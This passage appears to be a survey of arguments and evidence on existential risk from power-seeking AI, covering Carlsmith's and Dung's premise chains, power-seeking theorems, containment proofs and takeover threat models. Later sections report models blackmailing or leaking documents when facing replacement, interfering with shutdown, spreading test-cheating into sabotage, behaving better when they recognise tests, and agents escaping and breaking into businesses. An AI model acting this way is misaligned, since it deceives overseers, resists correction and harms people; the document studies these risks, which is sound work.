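3. If that happens, AI will follow that surpasses the cleverest human by as much as the cleverest human surpasses a mouse.

Therefore, AI of that last kind will exist.

Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Premise 3 has the same gap as step 4 of Good's reasoning. Chalmers filled it by assuming that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. On that assumption, if people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Fifty such rounds lead to more than a hundred times the original level. If each gain is only half as large as the last, progress levels off about 21 percent above the original level.

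Chalmers's conclusion is only about what machines will be able to do. An argument that they will cause a catastrophe also needs premises about what goals the machines will have and whether people can stop them.

### Carlsmith's six premises and their probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out numbered premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

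| Premise | Probability | What Carlsmith weighed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by other research and expert opinion |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks, but collections of specialized tools might do instead |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers don't directly control the goals that training produces, but tests should catch many faults |
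| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but earlier accidents should serve as warnings |
| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | The situation would be dire, but $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this premise much |

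Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. Modest increases in the probabilities of a few premises are enough to double the total. For example, raising premise 1 to 80 percent, premise 3 to 50 percent and premise 5 to 55 percent gives about 11 percent.

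Carlsmith warned readers not to take the figure too seriously. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He gave numbers mainly so that others could say where they disagreed.

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40 percent, even though he expected fully aligned AI to be very difficult to build, because the premise concerns safety in the situations a system will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by limiting what a system can do and where people use it, as well as by shaping its goals.

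For premise 5, Carlsmith reasoned that to gain power on a large scale, a system would have to avoid detection by people trying to stop it and get hold of computers, money and either human workers or automated factories. Developing new weapons might also take laboratories and slow physical experiments. People might respond to early failures with recalls, new laws or even bans, just as several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. He thought these defenses might fail if AI improved very quickly, or if cautious developers lost out to reckless competitors.

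### Dung's five premises

Dung, who had complained that warnings lacked systematic arguments, published one of his own in 2024. It resembles Carlsmith's, but its conclusion is that AI will disempower humanity, not that it might. In paraphrase:

1. By 2100 people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
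4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

Therefore, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

To support premise 1, Dung points out that AI works faster than a brain, never tires and is easy to copy. He thinks developers may reach AGI just by making today's kind of model larger, and cites Cotra's projection that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He concedes that a nuclear war or economic collapse could prevent this. Some critics think that neural networks lack an essential ingredient of intelligence, such as an understanding of causes. Dung answers that language models already show, in some form, most of the abilities these critics mention.

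Premise 2 relies on money, military rivalry and the spread of knowledge. As computing gets cheaper and methods leak, more and more groups will be able to build dangerous AI, and it takes only one reckless group to do so. One objection is that governments have kept nuclear weapons under some control. Dung replies that nuclear weapons require large, visible projects, earn no profits and frighten everyone. He also says that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might scare people into stopping, but that an AI clever enough to do serious damage might also be clever enough to wait until it could succeed.

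For premise 3, Dung argues that it is hard to specify everything people care about, and hard to ensure that a system still pursues the right goals in situations unlike its training. Some philosophers reply that a highly intelligent machine would also be ethical. Dung thinks an AI could write excellent papers on ethics without being motivated to act on their conclusions. Another objection is that developers will learn alignment from weaker systems, then use the first aligned AI to hold off misaligned ones. Dung accepts that this is possible, but only if alignment is fairly easy, lessons from weak systems carry over to dangerous ones, the first developer is responsible, and its AI is able to stop everyone else's.

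Dung's main reason for premise 4 is instrumental convergence. One objection is that the same reasoning applies to people, who seldom try to take over the world. Dung answers that hardly anyone could do it, and that some of those who could would hold back because they care about others. He takes another version of the objection more seriously. Human motives have no clear line between final goals and means, and if AI motives turn out the same way, nobody can infer that an AI will seek power on a vast scale. Dung grants that this is uncertain but suspects that training by reward tends to produce systems that optimize a fixed goal, the reward itself. That suspicion fits badly with part of his case for premise 3. If training reliably made the reward into the system's goal, developers would still have to worry about choosing the wrong reward, but much less about the system learning some other goal.

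Premise 5 is nearly true by definition, although it sounds like the boldest of the five. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as a chess champion is capable of beating a beginner. The premise can be false only if the AI succeeds after 2100. Anything that might defeat a takeover therefore counts against premise 1 instead, including military resistance, rival AI systems and Pinker's point that machines depend on people for electricity. Carlsmith considers these obstacles in a separate premise and gives it a probability of only 40 percent. Dung treats it as clear that a sufficiently intelligent AI could win, and under premise 1 he answers only objections about whether people can build one.

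Premise 1 would be easier to accept if an AI counted as capable when it had only a fair chance of success, but premise 5 would then need a real defense.

### Why multiplying the premises gives a minimum

Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to his five premises, and says that the resulting probability that all five are true is a lower bound on the probability of his conclusion. The argument is valid, so AI disempowers humanity in every future where all the premises are true, and it may also do so in some futures where a premise is false.

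A reader who gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.9 gets 0.9⁵, or about a 59 percent chance of disempowerment. A reader who gives each step 0.7 gets only about 17 percent, even though they also consider every step more likely than not.

Neither reader has taken Dung's definition of "capable" into account, though, which requires premise 5 to be nearly 1. With that change, the results are about 66 and 24 percent. Someone who doubts that AI could defeat humanity should lower premise 1, because lowering premise 5 as well would count the same doubt twice.

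Each figure has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that a disaster requires governments to ignore early warnings and then fail to contain the damage. A reader thinks governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that competent ones make each mistake 10 percent of the time and incompetent ones 90 percent. Each mistake on its own has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying the two gives 25 percent. But if governments have ignored the warnings, they are probably incompetent, so the probability that they also fail to contain the damage rises to 82 percent. The probability of both mistakes is therefore 0.50 × 0.82, or 41 percent.

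The result is a minimum only given the estimates used. If a reader's figures of 0.9 are too high, the actual risk may be well below 59 percent.

The figure is for disempowerment, not extinction. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, because AI could use the resources people need to live and would have little reason to keep them alive once it no longer needed their work, but he doesn't make this a premise. Adding it as a sixth premise with a probability of 50 percent would halve the result.

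### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Yudkowsky and others have argued that multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. If someone is reluctant to give any premise more than 90 percent, a conclusion that depends on twenty premises will get no more than about 12 percent, however good the evidence. People may also find it hard to judge a later premise as if the earlier ones had come true. To judge Carlsmith's premise 5, for example, they have to imagine a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power. Someone who imagines today's world with slightly better chatbots will underestimate the probability.

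Carlsmith discusses both problems, but points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his own argument with three premises. He put the probability that the systems are possible at 65 percent, that aligned ones are much harder to build at 35 percent, and that misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe at 20 percent. These multiply to 4.6 percent, close to his original result. He admitted that the check was weak, since he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. Giving the short version to people who had never seen the long one would be more informative.

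He also had two doubts in the other direction. His argument describes one quite specific way the future could go, and he thought such visions usually turn out wrong. And the people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

### Disasters that the arguments leave out

Some disasters could happen even if not all the premises were true. For instance, a laboratory might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises, and he left out misuse entirely. Dung says his argument gives only a minimum for the risk, mainly because people might deliberately set an AI against humanity.

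*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts disasters that kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Carlsmith and Dung are mainly concerned with AI that acts on its own goals. Moravec's robots outbid people for land and energy, and need not intend to kill anyone.

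Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5 percent and assigns another 2 percent to deliberate killings by people should have a total of up to 7 percent. Each estimate needs its own support, however. The possibility of terrorism is not evidence that AI will seek power, so it doesn't rebut a critic who rejects that premise.

### From useful power to a takeover

The premises about power-seeking have drawn the most detailed criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that their defenders establish a weaker claim than they need. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

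- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful, but an AI with several goals might likewise decide not to seize it because that would do too much harm to its other goals.

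Misalignment doesn't automatically remove such restraint. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to overthrow humanity. To do that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that such examples come mostly from very simple systems, and that none involves a fault nearly serious enough to support the argument.

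Thorstad also tested an example of Russell's, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumors because that is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model writes about an imaginary case may differ from what it would do with real power. Dung's remark about AI that writes ethics papers applies here too.

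The green tea example is a stronger objection to Dung's argument than to Carlsmith's. Dung counts any mismatch with the designers' goals as misalignment, so his premise 3 is easy to accept and his argument depends mostly on premise 4. Carlsmith's premise 3 is about systems that would seek power in unintended ways, which excludes harmless systems that just like green tea. That makes it harder to defend, as his 40 percent estimate for it reflects.

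Thorstad may also be asking for more than is necessary. He looks for proof that a wide range of agents would go to extremes, but Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments depend only on some agents doing so. If developers built a thousand powerful systems, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting a takeover, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. The chances would probably not be independent, however, because similar training would give many systems the same faults. A single rogue system would also have to overcome the other 999 or persuade them to join it.

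### Whether people lose power when AI gains it

AI could seize great power without leaving people powerless. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that most discussions of takeover try to show that AI might seize such power but neglect the further step to human disempowerment. He distinguishes three ways people might lose power. In domination, AI systems make people do things despite having no legitimate authority over them. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they lack food, shelter or friends. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences how civilization develops.

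People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if machines fed and housed them in comfort but never consulted them. One party can also gain power without taking it from another. A scientist who invents a vaccine gains the power to prevent a disease and makes nobody weaker. Influence over a particular decision is different, because the more AI systems determine the result, the less people do. Growth in the power of AI therefore threatens human influence more directly than human welfare.

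Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He sets extinction aside but notes that many decisions are currently made by people who want humanity to survive. Humanity would lose that safeguard if AI systems without that concern took over those decisions.

Whether an AI that gained great power would leave humanity in charge of its future is a question about premise 5 in Carlsmith's argument. It falls under premise 1 in Dung's, because an AI that left humanity in charge would not be "capable" in his sense.

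### A debate over what the premises mean

Philosophers have also examined the two theses from Bostrom on which these arguments rely. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced the case for existential risk to two premises, which they summarized on the forum LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

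Müller and Cannon object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The orthogonality thesis may be true of skill at finding means to an end, but they think a machine would escape human control only if it had a broader kind of intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change bad ones. If they are right, the argument is invalid even if each premise is true in its own sense of the word.

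In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reply that history is full of people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. They argue that general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in humans, so there is little reason to expect otherwise in machines.

Bales and colleagues also report that some parts of the instrumental convergence thesis may fail while others hold. Peter Salib, for example, has argued that an AI might avoid improving itself if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor, since it would then face an alignment problem of its own. That reluctance would slow Good's intelligence explosion, but the AI could still have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, so the motive for a takeover would remain. Bales and colleagues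 advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that developers are likely to produce in AI systems. They present the arguments as attempts to establish plausibility, not proof.

### Counting the ways to survive

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* published an approach that works backward from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

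- **Technical plateau:** Building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They argue that each of these is hard to rely on. Progress so far shows little sign of a technical plateau, and a ban would have to hold in every country despite the rewards for breaking it. Alignment is difficult partly because people and AI may compete for resources, and because an AI may object to people's plans to control it. Oversight has to keep working as AI grows more powerful. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, humanity would have only a 5 percent chance of lasting three thousand years.

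To estimate the risk, they take the chance that each way of surviving fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four. Their table gives the results for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
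| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that putting the risk below 5 percent requires a lot of confidence. To get the risk down to 5 percent, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 percent chance. These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Dung's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

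The method makes optimists explain their optimism, but its result can be as sensitive to the length of the list as Carlsmith's. If the moderate optimist added a fifth way to survive, also with a 50 percent chance, the estimated risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent.

Dung makes a related criticism in a reply in the same journal. The list leaves out futures in which many superhuman AI systems exist, some of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Overlooking a way to survive makes the risk look too high, so he treats the result as an upper bound. His own kind of argument leaves out ways to be destroyed, so it gives a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

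Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are willing to add this fifth story, but they doubt that it makes a large difference. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might not come. The comparison is somewhat weak, because people have long experience of friends missing parties and none of superintelligence.

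They also ask whether many AI systems would be safer than one. Suppose each superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 20 percent chance of survival. If there are many, about a fifth will be aligned, and if the systems bargain with each other, the aligned ones may secure a fifth of all resources and keep humanity alive. This advantage could disappear if the systems fought, or if the aligned ones were weaker than the rest.

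Another critic, Svarc, argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because they can all do serious damage, whereas people may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. Svarc also doubts that instrumental convergence is enough to make destruction likely. Cappelen and colleagues agree that it isn't enough by itself, but say they need it only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

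The choice between survival stories affects policy too. If a ban is the best hope, preventing every small accident may be a mistake, because a frightening accident could persuade governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents to build support for a ban. In their replies, they add that nobody should cause an accident for this purpose.

### What numbering the premises changed

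Numbered premises let critics specify which part of an argument they dispute. Thorstad can accept that people will build very capable AI and still object to the premises about power-seeking, and Bales can accept those premises too and ask what people would lose. They also help researchers organize evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. The review also lists a precondition that Carlsmith did not set out as a premise: some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training.

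Some disagreements are about whether such arguments are worth having. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract premises from podcast interviews, and paired Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen dismissed the case for existential risk as untestable. Yudkowsky described a route in which an AI notices that its computer is connected to the internet, finds a security flaw and gets out. Listing the premises helps a little, since anyone can check whether companies train AI on connected computers, and OpenAI's agents have since shown that an AI can break out of a test environment. Neither would establish that an AI would go on to seize control of the world.

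Numbering the premises does not show whether they are true. Carlsmith says his 40 percent for premise 3 is his own judgment, and the people in the survival table are invented. If one reader gives a premise 90 percent and another gives it 30, they know what they disagree about but still need evidence to settle it.

Progress in AI since 2021 supplies evidence for only some of the premises. If Carlsmith became certain that very capable planning systems are possible and that companies have strong incentives to build them, and kept his other figures unchanged, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. The remaining uncertainty is about whether training produces systems that seek power and whether people could stop them. Nobody can safely test a takeover, but researchers can use mathematics and experiments to study how training affects a system's goals.

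## Theorems and experiments offered as support

Omohundro and Bostrom defended instrumental convergence with examples such as the chess robot and the machine that calculates pi. Such examples can mislead, because a writer may pick goals that happen to make taking over useful. Alex Turner and four colleagues therefore looked for a proof that would cover every goal.

### Two doors and four endings

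*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, uses a Markov decision process, a standard model that works like a one-player board game. The board has a finite number of states, and in each state the player chooses an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the player collects on each visit. A reward t steps later counts only γᵗ as much, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the player's patience. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total.

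Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they draw many reward functions from a probability distribution and ask how well an optimal player would do, on average, from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total that an optimal player collects starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting position, which the player can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

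Suppose the player faces two doors. The first leads to a room with three exits and the second to a room with one. Each exit leads to a different end state, where the player stays forever. The four end states have random rewards between 0 and 1, and nothing else on the board has any reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the first door is the right choice three times in four. The first room also has more power under the formula, which here reduces to the average of the best reward the player can reach. That average is 3/4 for three random numbers and 1/2 for one.

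The theorem itself doesn't need random rewards. Take any four different numbers, say 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the end states, and in 18 of them the 10 lies behind the first door. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for very patient players. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes behind one door include a copy of those behind another, then

P(first door is optimal) ≥most P(second door is optimal)

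The symbol ≥most means that, for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favor the first door as favor the second. The theorem guarantees only this, and the three-to-one ratio comes from counting the cases in this example.

The theorem is best known for its application to switching a machine off. If being off is one of 100 states a robot could end up in, it is the best state under only one in 100 random reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

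How often the player chooses each door depends heavily on its patience. If the two rooms had random rewards of their own, a player with a γ of 0 would consider only those rewards and choose each door half the time. In another of the paper's examples, the more powerful of two states is the better choice for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

The board also has no people on it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when such agents would disempower others. They also cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal, that designers try to choose good rewards, and that the paper's results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

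### What the count leaves out

Thorstad argued against treating such results as forecasts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence goes further. He observes that the shutdown result concerns how an AI responds when people try to stop it. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, the result would give reason to expect it to resist shutdown. That supports Carlsmith's premise 5, that the problem would grow out of control, but not premise 4, that some systems will seek power over people. Power in the theorem's sense is harmless in itself, since an AI that wants to save whales also does better with more options.

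Thorstad's next objection imagines a place called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and which contains many states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Adding Dreamland to the two-door example would replace the single end state behind the second door with 97 sheep-counting states. By the theorem's way of counting, the second door would then be best for 97 random goals in 100. If that is right, developers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown because it relies on the same method.

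A defender could answer that only states that differ in ways an agent would care about should count. Unlike Dreamland, being switched on allows many such states. But counting this way requires some idea of what the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without one.

Thorstad's last objection concerns how goals arise. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, and values the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If those values were shuffled in every possible way, a crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements. That does not mean he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Garfinkel made the same point with his example of airplane windows. The objection is sound, but it works only if training shapes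 an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's, which the theorem's defenders doubt.

### How weak the tendency is for a random goal

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what a perfectly rational AI would then probably do. He finds that it would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that it would choose to protect its own survival, improve its own mind, develop technology or acquire resources.

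The two doors help explain how a tendency can be real but weak. If chance picked the exit behind the first door, the player would be comparing the average of three random rewards with a single random reward, and each would be higher half the time. The first door's whole advantage therefore comes from being able to choose the exit. Even with that choice, a small difference in the number of options has a small effect. If 51 of 100 end states lay behind the first door, it would be the best choice only 51 percent of the time.

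Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humanity could even reduce an AI's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

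*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and tries to state precisely an "important kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence. But it concedes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the tendency doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

None of this shows that trained AI is safe. Companies train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, for which money, computing power and time are often useful. The goals this training produces could favor power more often than random goals do, or much less if the training goes well. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair".

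### Turner's doubts about his own theorem

Turner came to doubt that the theorem applies to trained systems, because it treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, he later argued, reward is a signal that adjusts the network and strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behavior. The network doesn't have to pursue reward itself, much as a person who learned manners through praise may stay polite when nobody is there to praise them. If he is right, counting reward functions doesn't count the goals that training could produce. Turner has called the focus on optimal policies misleading and written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems of this kind.

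He has a higher opinion of a 2022 sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The result covers many kinds of decision-makers, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect what they do. Even a player that always picked the worst end state would go through the first door three times in four, because the worst state is also equally likely to be any of the four. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on intelligence. To apply the result to a real AI, someone would still have to show that training could about as easily have pointed the system at a harmful goal as at a harmless one.

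In September 2024 Turner wrote that he was no longer so pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from misuse. He based his far gloomier estimate of October 2026 on what might emerge from large training runs, not on the theorem.

### A proof that containment can't be guaranteed

A different theorem concerns whether people could keep a superintelligence under control, whatever its goals. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, build on a result that Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no procedure can correctly tell which is which for every program and input. The argument about containment runs as follows:

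1. Suppose somebody has a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a new one that first runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the original program finishes.
4. So the checker could tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

Therefore, no such checker exists.

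Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain it.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake. It is consistent with a checker that is wrong about one program in a trillion, as well as one that is wrong half the time. The paper grants that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. The assumption that the machine can run any program also holds for an ordinary laptop, apart from its limited memory. In a preprint of the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubted that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

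The result also depends heavily on the paper's definition of containment, which requires a strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A guard who blocked everything he couldn't verify might prevent all harm and still fail this test, because he would block harmless actions too. That would make the machine less useful, which Vinge had expected to be a competitive disadvantage.

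CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that engineers need to judge only the program they have built, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a complex system may still be unpredictable in practice, which is the more pressing problem with today's neural networks. The impossibility theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it gives no reason to put the chance that oversight fails at one in ten rather than one in a billion.

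### What models have done in laboratories

Thorstad describes several experiments on what training produces in simple systems. In one, researchers wanted a program to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to turn the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a program learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. Where trees were scarce, it kept chopping as fast as it could until the forest was gone. These results support the claim that training can instill goals nobody intended, which is part of Carlsmith's premise 3 and nearly all of Dung's. They are weak evidence about language models, which have far more information about what people want.

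Several studies in 2025 tested language models directly. In one, Anthropic placed sixteen models from several companies in fictional workplaces, where they learned that they faced replacement or that their employer's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. Telling the models not to do these things reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. This is relevant to Carlsmith's and Dung's premise 4, that some misaligned systems will seek power. However, Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and it knew of no such behavior in real use.

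Palisade Research gave models simple problems and warned them that they might be shut down partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish, even when instructed to allow it. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the interference in other models but did not always eliminate it. Clearer wording should not remove a drive to survive, so confusion probably explains a good part of the original result.

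Two further studies bear on premise 3 and concern how hard it is to correct such faults. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, including sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this spread. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, trained models not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell about thirtyfold. But the models also became more likely to recognize that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

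Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute criticized much of this work in 2025. They compared it to the work of researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who claimed to have taught apes language but relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper comparisons and read human motives into what they saw. The criticism applies least to studies that change one condition at a time, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did.

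### What happened outside the laboratory

The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial scenario, because the agents broke into real businesses. Agents therefore sometimes take serious actions that their developers never wanted. Pachocki's account of how OpenAI's agents escaped in July suggests that their training carried over only partly to a new situation.

A list of incidents can't show how often such things happen, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in a million ends in a break-in. There would be ten break-ins a day, even though agents behave well 99.9999 percent of the time. Someone could cite the same record as proof that alignment is failing or that it nearly always works. For an argument about extinction, the rare failures matter more if a single one could cause extinction,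 and so far none has come close to that. Carlsmith's premise 4 requires over $1 trillion of damage from systems that seek power, whereas an agent may break into a computer merely because that is the quickest way to complete its task.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, gives the broadest official assessment, though it came out in February, before these incidents. It defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help. They reported wide disagreement about how likely it is to happen. The July escape shows that agents had become more capable of causing trouble than many people had assumed in February, but it was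 not a loss of control in the report's sense.

### Premises beyond the reach of experiment

The same report noted that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which limits what any test can show. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 times has about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 independent tests without a fault. So 3,000 clean results are good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the tests resemble real use. If the system can tell the difference, the results apply only to its behavior in tests, however many are run. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme case. Researchers can look for signs of it by studying a model's internal workings, or by checking whether a model behaves differently when it believes a situation is real, but they can't test for it directly by putting a system in a position to seize power.

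Carlsmith's first two premises, that very capable systems are possible and that there are strong incentives to build them, don't need a special experiment, because companies test them by trying to build such systems. Premise 5, that the problem would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone, is harder to test. Testers can measure some of the abilities a takeover might require, such as finding security flaws or working unsupervised for days, but not how governments, armies and rival AI systems would respond, or whether the response would come in time. Dung's definition of "capable" already includes winning, so his premise 1 is at least as hard to test.

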